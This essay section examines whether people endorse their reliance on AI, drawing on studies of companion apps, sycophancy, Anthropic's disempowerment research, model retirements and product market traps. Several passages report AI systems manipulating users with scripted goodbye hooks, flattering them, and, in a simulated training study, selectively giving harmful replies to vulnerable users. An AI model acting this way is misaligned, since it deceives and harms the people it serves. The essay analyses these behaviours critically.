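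Guilt didn't explain it either, even for the plea. This counts slightly against the view that the plea is manipulative because it causes misplaced guilt, though guilt may take longer to develop than the fifteen minutes people spent with Jessie. The hook can be manipulative without causing guilt. A friend who says "one more thing" normally has something to say, but Jessie's line came from a script and didn't refer to anything in particular. On Klenk's account, this looks like a clear case of carelessness, since the line keeps people there without giving them any reason to stay.

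De Freitas and colleagues also asked 1,137 people to read one of these exchanges and say how they would react. On a 100-point scale, their inclination to stop using the app averaged 70 after the plea, 46 after a neutral goodbye and 43 after the hook. They rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so perhaps they recognised the manipulation and didn't much mind it. A company that judged these messages by complaints and cancellations would drop the plea and keep the hook, which holds people more than twice as long.

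### How training on approval can reward influence

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' farewells come from training, from developers' instructions to the model or from some other part of the design. Training could produce them without anybody wanting them. If a developer rewards a model for longer conversations, and conversations with a hook last longer, the model will learn to use hooks.

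Training on people's approval can have the same effect. Suppose raters compare two correct answers to the programmer's question. One explains how she could check the code, and the other says any competent engineer can see that it is safe. If the raters prefer the confident answer, training makes answers like it more common. The rating doesn't show whether they preferred it because it was better or because it made them less inclined to look for faults. Careful raters with time to check would catch some of this, but ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up are seldom careful. Preference models have also sometimes scored flattering answers above correct ones.

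A model can also learn to target only the people it can influence. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes taking a safety-trained model and training it further to get a thumbs-up from users. The model's ratings rose, but in rare cases it gave harmful replies to particular people. The paper's example is Pedro, a fictional user whose methamphetamine addiction appears in the chatbot's memory. The users were simulated, so the results show that such training can produce this behavior and don't measure how often it happens in products. But they suggest that a developer who tests a model on typical users could miss the problem entirely.

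In a milder case involving a real product, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it praised almost anything they said. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A few expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trials with users looked good.

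OpenAI then developed tests for sycophancy and trained its models on examples that tend to produce excessive agreement. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that lets outsiders test models for sycophancy and other behaviors. These are real improvements, and the rates that Cheng and colleagues found in older models such as GPT-4o may overstate the problem in newer ones. But OpenAI chose the prompts and graded the results itself, and a model that passes a test for excessive praise can still side with a user in a quarrel with his brother.

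Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will solve the problem on their own, because users prefer the models that flatter them. Users do object when flattery becomes obvious, as OpenAI's withdrawal of its update shows, but they are less likely to object to flattery that they mistake for fairness. Developers can no longer say that they couldn't have foreseen sycophancy. If foreseeable effects are enough for responsibility, as *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests they might be, a company that now trains on users' approval without checking for sycophancy is negligent, even if nobody there wants to manipulate anyone.

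## What users say when they look back

A developer can't learn much from a lack of complaints, but users give plenty of other evidence about what they would endorse on reflection. They return or stop returning, rate responses thumbs up or thumbs down, write that they regret sending a message, and set timers on their own phones. Some of this evidence is much better than the rest.

### Ranking the evidence

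A measure is good evidence of endorsement if people who would approve of their reliance after thinking about it would score differently from people who wouldn't. By this standard, the common measures rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

1. Use. People go back to things they value and also to things they can't leave alone.
2. Ratings at the time. A thumbs-up at least expresses an opinion, but the user usually gives it before she has seen what comes of the advice. It also concerns one conversation and not her habit of having them.
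3. Later regret. By this point she knows more about the consequences. Regret counts heavily against a kind of reliance, but a lack of regret counts for much less in its favour.
4. Limits people set on themselves. Someone who blocks an app after eleven at night has thought about her use of it and is giving something up to change it.
5. Choices after time without the product. She can compare two recent periods of her own life, and the habit has had time to weaken.

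Even the last of these can mislead. A programmer who spends a month without her AI assistant may go back to it only because her colleagues kept using theirs. People may also limit their use out of guilt that they picked up from newspaper articles and wouldn't defend. Economists sometimes ask what people would pay to keep a product or be rid of it, but the answers depend partly on who else uses it. Still, a company that knows only how often people use its product and how they rate it has the two weakest kinds of evidence.

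### Why heavy use can be worth little

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a bowl of crisps to show why use is weak evidence of what people want. A guest at a party eats nearly all the crisps without noticing. His host could conclude that he loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. If he had eaten a bowl of salad instead, he might be glad of a refill.

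Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self that thinks ahead. She looks through a series of items, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to her impulsive self, she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise her considered self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how she tends to behave once there.

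Suppose that each item takes up time worth 1 to her elsewhere, and that an item is worth *v* on average while she is still interested. After each item there is a probability *q* that she wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her considered self. Finally, *p* is the probability that an item sets off her impulsive self. It follows that she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and sees another *p*/(1 − *p*) after she has had enough. The expected value of a visit is therefore:

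(*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

The table gives some invented figures for an app whose items are worth 2 to her.

| Version of the app | Items she wants | Items she sees after that | Total | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some pull (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong pull (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
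| Slightly stronger pull (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.92) | 10 | 11.5 | 21.5 | −1.5, so she stays away |
| No pull, but more that she wants (*q* ≈ 0.947, *p* = 0) | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

A company that increased its app's pull on impulse would see her visits grow from 10 items to 14 and then 19, and might see this as success until she deleted the app. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account have often been among the platform's heaviest users. The table also has two versions in which she sees 19 items, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 19, and the company can't tell from the length of her visits which one it has built.

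In this model, the platform is designed to make its users happy, but it harms them because it infers what they want from what they do. To avoid this harm, it would have to change what it measures.

The model fits video feeds better than chatbots, because someone talking to a chatbot has to type something to continue. But a companion that answers every goodbye with "one more thing" raises *p* much as a video that plays automatically does. The invented programmer's heavy use may be more like the salad, since she opens her assistant when she has code to write. Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that every appeal to impulse makes people worse off, and they say the conflict differs from person to person.

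They assume that the considered self's preferences are the person's real ones. Watson's question to Frankfurt about why one desire should represent what a person really wants applies here, because the model gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the crisps. The model also assumes that the considered self correctly predicts her own weakness. If she underestimates it, she will keep opening the app even when her visits make her worse off.

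### Limits people set on themselves

People seem to underestimate their own dependence. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports a randomised experiment on social media use. The economists paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period, and gave some a tool for limiting their own future screen time.

People who had been paid to cut down kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. People who had the tool for limiting their use also cut it substantially, although they could have ignored the tool. Someone content with her own use has little reason to restrict it, so Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of a problem with self-control. They also found signs that people were only partly aware of the problem and paid too little attention to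 how habits form. They estimate, using their own model, that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

This is better evidence than a survey in which people say they use their phones too much, because the participants acted on their opinion. The result also suggests that more than two-thirds of social media use is not due to a lack of self-control. People may endorse some of that use, but they may also have adapted to it or be misinformed about it, and neither would lead them to set a limit.

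The same method could work for AI. A company could let users block a companion after midnight, or set a coding assistant to wait until they had spent ten minutes on a problem themselves, and then count how many users chose these limits. The results would be most informative about people like the woman with the companion, who can change her evenings without asking anyone. A programmer with a deadline might set no limit because her manager wouldn't accept slower work.

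### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, ran the largest study of regret about AI. They started with 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the transcripts and the researchers worked from summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations that were plainly technical or factual, which left 110,233.

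Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining conversations for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't express their values. It rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, a user who regularly asked questions like whether they were a good person would score moderate, and one who trusted no ethical guidance but the AI's would score severe.

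Sharma and colleagues call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or what she did next. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness, and so could mislead her even if he never does. The man who has an assistant write his family messages would probably be rated above "none" for actions, whether or not he would stand by every word.

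To check the ratings, the researchers had a person rate 50 conversations for the same risks and for four related factors, such as attachment and vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except severe. The researchers also deliberately included extra severe cases, so the check can't show how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary conversations, where severe cases are so rare that even a few false alarms would distort the figures. The first filter also missed some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded 11.7% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe for at least one risk.

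Severe ratings were rare. The risk of false belief was rated severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the research gives severe rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, and mild rates of between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each risk. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of false belief.

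The rates also vary widely by topic. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had a moderate or severe rating for at least one risk (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%). The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. So the overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for code. They are a poor guide to conversations about a user's marriage, for example, and they come from a general assistant, not a companion app.

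### Ratings and regret

In 0.018% of conversations, the transcript contained signs of actual harm, in that users had acted on Claude's advice or drafts and regretted it. Typically they had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to write things like "it wasn't me". They had done roughly what the man with the family messages does, and they disowned the result almost at once.

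In another 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs. Some became convinced of elaborate conspiracies and, as a result, ended relationships or confronted people. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations using a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. For all three risks, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. It was much lower in conversations where users regretted what they had done, but still above average in those where users had adopted false beliefs.

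Part of the contrast comes from the definitions, which weakens the evidence that people like this kind of help until they see its consequences. The classifier counted an action as harmful only if the user also expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that it didn't reflect her own judgment, and people who write "you made me do stupid things" are likely to click thumbs down too. For false beliefs, the classifier required only that the user had clearly come to hold one. Ratings were also lower for value judgments that users later disowned, but this finding is less certain because the team never found a genuine example on which to test that classifier.

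The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because the definition didn't guarantee them. They show why a lack of regret is not endorsement. A person can regret a false belief only after discovering that it is false, and the more convincing the conversation was, the less likely she is to check. She would be grateful whether Claude had informed her or misled her, so her gratitude is not evidence of either. Similarly, the father has no regrets because he hasn't noticed that his daughter has stopped confiding in him.

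People who come to regret a conversation may never go back to it to say so. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss anyone who complained in a new conversation or to another person. They therefore regard their counts as a likely lower bound.

People may also regret things they would not reject on reflection. A man whose former girlfriend blocks him after he sends her a message Claude wrote may disown it because it failed. If she had taken him back, he might have been proud of it. The classifier was instructed to exclude people who only regretted a bad result, but it is hard to tell from a few angry lines whether someone regrets relying on Claude or just how things turned out.

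Some users disapproved of their reliance on AI but continued it. In one group of conversations, people described the AI as their only or main emotional outlet. About half of them called this a problem but kept using it. Frankfurt would probably class them with the unwilling addict. Usage data alone wouldn't show their disapproval, so a company that relied on it would count them among its most loyal customers.

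The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or may have had fewer technical failures to report. Mental health made up a larger share of the ratings in the months when conversations about it carried more of this risk (r = 0.92). This could mean that risky conversations attract people, but the researchers note that the same pattern could appear if users disliked such conversations on every topic and disliked them least when they were about mental health.

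### What a preference model rewards

These ratings matter more if developers train on them, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which supplies the reward during training, favours responses that take over a user's judgment. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited such a response, and kept the 360 that most reliably produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering.

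The researchers next had the preference model select its top-rated response from larger and larger sets of these responses, up to all 32. The share of disempowering responses it selected barely changed as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured them. This model, which was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, seems neither to have encouraged disempowering ones nor to have done much to prevent them. That is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but a developer who wanted an assistant to protect its users' judgment couldn't rely on this kind of training to produce one.

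One example raises a doubt about what the test measured. Someone with a report due at five hasn't eaten by early afternoon, can't think straight, and asks the AI to decide what to do. One response orders the user to stop and eat, take a short break, then work for 45 minutes. The other also advises eating first, but adds that the user knows best and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14, and the researchers classify the first as disempowering.

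It is hard to see what this person loses by taking the first response. They asked for a decision because they were too tired to make one, and would probably be grateful the next morning. The researchers admit that their grader was noisy and sometimes rated responses with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "you know best". An assistant could therefore pass the test by ending every answer with a polite disclaimer.

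The paper also accepts that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, at least some users may want an AI to make certain decisions for them, and would still want this on reflection. People regularly ask doctors and mechanics what they would do, and feel relieved to be told. The paper doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to accept someone's authority.

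We can't tell from the ratings how much of the deference people would endorse, because someone who has sensibly handed over a decision and someone who can no longer make one may both click thumbs up. The person with the report defers for one afternoon and can judge the next day how it went. Other users in the study asked whether they should shower or eat first, and wanted instructions before almost everything they did. Many of them dismissed the help of therapists or relatives. Even if they say they are happy to defer, they may no longer be able to tell if it is going badly.

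Anthropic had an interest in the study's results because it was studying its own product, and outsiders can't examine the transcripts. However, the findings aren't especially flattering to Claude, and the team published its classifier instructions so that others could apply them elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the users weren't passively manipulated, because they sought these responses and usually accepted them with little resistance. That is true of many of the conversations, but people in the sycophancy experiments also chose to trust a chatbot that flattered them, and they called it objective.

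### Dependence in other people

Interviews can reveal opinions that people never type into a chatbot. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed thirteen interns and junior software developers in Brazil. When asked whether AI creates dependence, nearly all said yes, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves. One said that colleagues become "hostage to a prompt", but that he used AI as a tool for explaining and learning.

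Two participants answered differently. One was afraid of feeling lost in more complex situations. The other said that just having to replace Claude with GPT "would wreck me". He also said that he could probably send a rocket to NASA with AI, but not without it.

The others may have been right about themselves. Bastos recruited many participants through his own contacts, and people who agree to discuss their habits for a study may be more careful than their colleagues. But if most junior developers believe that dependence is common and that they have escaped it, many of them must be wrong. Some people do admit to being dependent, as about a quarter of young chatbot users did in the survey by Milton and colleagues. Developers may find it harder because calling themselves dependent implies that they can't do their job.

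The interviews also contain some evidence of endorsement. Most of the developers had a rule about when to use AI, and it depended more on whether they could check the result than on deadlines or difficulty. They gave AI standard tasks, such as page layouts and automated tests, and made decisions about a system's overall design themselves. Some also refused to use code they didn't understand, asked the AI to explain itself, or practised by hand. These self-imposed limits suggest that the developers would approve of relying on AI only for work they can check.

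They didn't always follow the rule. One let AI write part of a financial system without understanding the business rule behind it. The client spotted the mistake, and the team had to undo the work. Bastos and Ribeiro acknowledge that interviews rely on people's own accounts, which may make their behavior sound more consistent than it is.

A more serious problem is that the rule depends on a skill that AI may keep them from acquiring. Most of the developers thought they learned less deeply with AI than they would have by reading and making mistakes, and one expected never to be as good as programmers who had trained without it. Bastos and Ribeiro point out that people used to learn to judge code this way. So a junior developer can sincerely approve of relying on AI wherever she can check its work, while becoming less able to tell where that is. Her approval is good evidence about her present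 reliance, but researchers should ask her again in a few years.

### Asking again after a break

People who have recently gone without AI should be better able to judge it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, those who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely but went back to it afterwards.

Their return to ChatGPT after the break is only weak evidence that they endorsed their earlier use. Some may have decided that help with their work was worth a little loneliness. Others may have reopened it on the first morning because they were allowed to, without connecting it with how they had felt during the break. A small average change in loneliness would be hard for any one person to notice.

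A trial could find out more by combining this break with the tool from *Digital Addiction*. After participants had spent two weeks without AI, the researchers would tell them what had changed on average, including how much work they had left unfinished and how often they had seen friends. Each participant could then set separate limits on using AI for work, advice and company over the next three months, or set none. If most people set no limits on their assistants at work and made the same choice when asked again, critics should accept that these users endorse their reliance on AI at work. If the same people blocked their companions after midnight, the companies that make companions should accept that these users don't endorse using them that late.

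## What one person's endorsement leaves out

Suppose the woman with the AI companion goes without it for two weeks, hears what the trials found, sets no limits on her evenings, and gives the same answer a year later. By every standard discussed so far, she endorses her reliance. But she can speak only for herself, and only about the product as it is now. Her approval doesn't settle whether a company should be able to change or withdraw something she depends on at will, or whether people would be better off if nobody used such products.

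### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. His example is a slave whose master happens to be kind and leaves him alone. Pettit thinks this slave isn't free at all, because the master could interfere at any moment and nothing would stop him. The slave does as he likes only by permission, and would be wise to keep the master happy.

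Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary, roughly, if nothing forces the person with that power to consider the other's interests. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes someone who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for it at once and she refuses, she interferes with him without dominating him, because she is following his instructions. A user who tells her companion app to lock at midnight is in the same position as the cupboard's owner, provided the company can't quietly drop the rule.

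The objection to the deferential wife was that she had too few convictions of her own. Pettit's objection applies even to someone who has many. Agreeing to the arrangement doesn't answer it, because a man who freely sold himself into slavery would still have a master.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that Pettit rejects, reply that the slave has lost little freedom if the master is very unlikely to interfere. If the slave has to grovel to keep the master kind, he has lost the option of not grovelling, and they can count that as a loss too. This reply is good, but it offers little reassurance to users of AI, because companies often change and withdraw their products.

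It is less obvious that a company can dominate its customers. A café owner doesn't dominate his regulars just because he could close tomorrow, since refusing to go on supplying something isn't normally interference. But Pettit counts it as interference when a chemist exploits a customer's urgent need for a medicine by demanding an extortionate price. A supplier's power over a customer therefore seems to depend on how much the customer would lose by going without, and on whether she can get the same thing elsewhere.

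The hypothetical programmer is fairly safe by this standard, because several companies sell assistants that write code. The woman is less safe if no other company can supply the companion she knows. Unlike a master, the companion's maker can't stop her from changing jobs or leaving town, so it has power over only part of her life. But that part grows as she becomes more dependent, even if the company always treats her well.

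### Two companies change their products

Users of the Replika app can choose to have an AI friend, partner or spouse. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The company, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". Customers didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

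Pettit would probably treat the Italian authority differently from Luka, since courts and voters can hold a public authority to account. But that protects Italians, not a subscriber in Ohio, who had no vote in Italy and no say in Luka's decision to apply the change to her as well.

Many people used GPT-4o, a general assistant, for company. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*) when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from the service. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option. In September an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

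When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it acted a little like the kindly master. It acknowledged that some people needed more time and preferred the model's way of talking, and it gave them what they wanted, but it kept the power to take the model away again. One user wrote, "I forgive you if you keep 4o forever", which sounds like someone trying to keep a master happy. Many others were openly furious, though, and people who really live at someone else's mercy can seldom risk showing such anger.

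*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), published in the Harvard Gazette in September 2026, describes a study of both episodes. De Freitas and his colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, and about 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

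These are word counts, not diagnoses, and people who post on such forums may react more strongly than most users. Forums about ordinary software also fill with complaints after an unpopular update, though people don't usually describe an updated spreadsheet program as "someone else".

De Freitas told the Gazette that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. He said the risk is that the company's actions can then harm them emotionally. This is close to Pettit's view, except that Pettit would say the users were already unfree in this respect before either company changed anything.

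### Whether the protesters endorsed their attachment

Some observers treated the #keep4o protest as a symptom of dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites research on companion apps that supports reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do. It also cites a researcher's warning that tuning a model to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If that is what happened, the protest was an effect of dependence and is poor evidence that the dependence was acceptable.

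The posts could also mean that many protesters had considered their attachment and stood by it. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for things like work. One writer defended the connection between people and AI as "a bond that matters". Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called this a basic right.

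Lai found that posts about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. So at least part of the protest was about how OpenAI had treated its customers. Much of the link to rights language comes from just 31 posts with words like "forced", so it may not be reliable.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 36.7% mentioned trust or an established relationship, 29.3% users' rights, and 28.2% the lack of an equal replacement. (GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model under discussion, sorted the posts.)

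These people look very different from the Reddit users who kept deleting and reinstalling an app. They publicly defended their reliance and gave reasons for it, and some were still doing so after OpenAI described emotional reliance on GPT-4o as unhealthy. Their grief isn't evidence that they would reject their reliance on reflection, just as a widow's grief isn't evidence that she would reject her marriage.

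The posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o can't show how many users endorsed their attachment, because people who were relieved to be rid of it had no reason to join. All 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts. People also write differently for an audience, and some may have worked out their case by talking it over with GPT-4o. At most, one can conclude that some users probably did endorse their attachment, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss all of them as addicts.

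Even those users gained no protection from endorsing their reliance, because OpenAI could end it with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI may have had good reasons to do so, but the users could not make it justify the decision to anyone.

### Leaving, moving and having a say

One way to reduce a company's power over its customers is to make it easy for them to leave. In *Freedom in the Market* (2006), Pettit argues that an employee who can readily find another job is not at her employer's mercy, and the same should be true of customers. But only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai attributes this to many users seeing their companion as inseparable from the model. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

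Other users are more flexible. When the earlier companion app Soulmate closed, some people tried to recreate their companions on another service. Some people with ChatGPT companions respond to updates by writing instructions for how the companion should behave, or by moving it to another platform, according to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026).

A right to take one's conversations elsewhere would help people who see their companion as a character that any good model could play. It would do little for the user who lost Rui, because that user would need the model itself. OpenAI's most recent fixed version of GPT-4o for developers dates from November 2024, so it doesn't preserve the later version that ChatGPT users knew.

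Users could also have more of a say in changes. Protest worked in August 2025 but failed the following February, so users can't rely on it. Asking users for their opinions doesn't reduce a company's power if it can ignore the answers. A contract promising a year's notice would reduce it, because the company couldn't back out when keeping the promise became expensive.

Giving current users a veto would go too far. The Italian order was meant to protect children, and a company that finds its model encouraging delusions should be able to withdraw it the same day. Pettit's theory allows this, since he objects only to unchecked power. The company would have to give reasons that someone else could examine, and users would need a decent way to end their relationship with the model. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform had designed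 such an ending as of February 2026.

Someone who thinks endorsement is enough could answer that the company's power is just one more fact for the user to consider. Perhaps the woman has no complaint if she knows that her companion could vanish in a fortnight and still approves. But the company has the same power over everyone who uses the app, including people who would object and can't bring themselves to leave, and she can't give it permission on their behalf.

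### Products people use and would rather not have

Whether a person endorses their own use can also depend on what other people do. A student may use Instagram because everyone else does, and wish that nobody did. If a researcher asked whether she endorsed her own use, she could sincerely say yes, because the alternative is to be the only one without it.

The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth call this a product market trap. People in one use a product although they would be better off if it didn't exist. In the experiments reported by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, and published in the American Economic Review by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), more than 1,000 American college students put a price on TikTok, Instagram or digital maps in three steps:

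1. Each user said how much money she would need to give up her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs.
2. She answered again on the assumption that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at her university to give up their accounts too, for payment.
3. She chose between leaving things as they were and switching off every participating student's account, including her own. The researchers then varied the money attached to each option, to find out how much she would pay for a switch-off or need to be paid to accept one.

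The researchers told students that a computer would pick an offer at random, and that anyone whose price was below it would receive the offer, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. They also said the other students would get just enough money to make up for losing their accounts, so that a student deciding for everyone needn't worry about harming them.

| Average value to current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
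|---|---|---|
| Keeping her account while others keep theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping her account when the others have been asked to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Having the platform on campus at all | −$24 | −$6 |

On average, a TikTok user wanted $55 to leave by herself but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. These figures are consistent because they compare her present life with two different alternatives. Let *A* be how well off she is when she and others use TikTok, and *B* how well off she would be if only the others used it, both measured relative to a campus without TikTok. The price of leaving alone is *A* − *B*, while the value to her of TikTok's existence is *A*. She is in a trap when *A* − *B* is positive and *A* is negative. If *A* is −$24 and *A* − *B* is $55, then *B* is −$79, so TikTok makes her worse off, but being the only person without it would be much worse.

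The students' own explanations support this. Of the Instagram users who would have preferred a world without the app, 76% said they stayed for fear of missing out, and 11% mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%. Most of these students didn't blame weak self-control, so a tool for limiting their own screen time wouldn't have solved their problem.

Digital maps are a useful comparison because they are also popular and run by large technology companies. *Would you pay to quit TikTok and Instagram?* (Martin, 2024) reports that 57% of Instagram users would prefer a world without Instagram, but only 4% of map users would prefer one without digital maps. (The economists' own later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), gives 5% for maps.) So the Instagram result can't be due only to a general dislike of technology.

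The evidence has serious gaps. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused would have preferred a world without the app. The campus-wide switch-off never happened, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up. But participants thought it had about a 45% chance of going ahead, so they may not have treated the choice as purely hypothetical.

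The averages also don't show how much users disagreed. In the third step, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to switch the platform off. Yet only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Perhaps some wanted a break from it on campus but were happy for it to exist elsewhere.

The second row of the table suggests that it is also hard for people to escape a trap by agreeing to quit together. Students would still have wanted $39 in payment to give up TikTok after the researchers had asked everyone else to stop. On average, they preferred a campus without TikTok, but if others were leaving, they would rather have kept using it themselves.

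### What people would accept to give up AI

The best-known estimates of what AI is worth to its users come from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). The economists surveyed representative samples of American adults in July 2025 and March 2026. They offered each AI user a single amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted at each amount, they estimated the average payment users would need.

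The average payment users would accept to give up AI for a month rose from $98 in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. Over twelve months and about 115 million adult users, the 2026 figure amounts to $172 billion in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. But the average is high because a few people value AI very highly. Half of users would have given it up for about $11, while 12% refused even $500.

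The survey was hypothetical, so people may have named amounts they wouldn't have accepted in practice. A greater problem for judging endorsement is that the survey asked only about the respondent's own access. In this it resembled the first step of the social media experiment, but it had no equivalent of the third. An example with two invented programmers shows why this matters. All figures are in dollars a month, relative to a world in which nobody has AI.

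| | With AI, while others have it | Without AI, while others have it | Price of giving it up alone | Value of AI existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First programmer | 124.50 | 0 | 124.50 | 124.50 |
| Second programmer | −25.50 | −150 | 124.50 | −25.50 |

The first programmer finishes her work sooner and goes home. The second works as hard as ever, because her manager now expects twice the code, and without AI she would fall behind her colleagues. Both would ask for $124.50, so the survey can't show which situation a respondent is in. For the same reason, the rise since 2025 could mean that AI tools have become more useful or that going without them has become more of a handicap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures leave out harms and benefits to other people, so this is not a criticism of what they set out to measure.

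Some people may use AI because others do, even if they would prefer that nobody used it. Young programmers have described pressure to keep up with people who use AI, and a student whose classmates all submit polished essays may feel she has no choice but to use it too. Many Americans also use chatbots without expecting AI to benefit society. But someone can be pessimistic about AI because of its effects on jobs or elections and still be glad to have a chatbot.

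A better test would be to ask people who use AI at work or in class the question from the third step: how much would they pay, or need to be paid, for a month in which nobody in their group used it? The group would be hard to choose. If only one company's programmers stopped, they might lose customers to a rival, so the experiment would have to cover everyone they compete with. And even if programmers were in a trap, their customers might be getting better software for less money. Competition often makes life better for everyone except the people competing, and few people want to abolish it because it is hard on them.

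The comparison with Instagram is weaker for the woman with the AI companion, because other people's companions don't make her feel left out. But if her friends spend their evenings with their own companions, they have less time for her, and hers becomes the best company available. She could then endorse spending her evenings with it and still wish that nobody had started using companions.

### Sensible delegation and lost influence

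Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seizes power and no one makes a decision that looks foolish.

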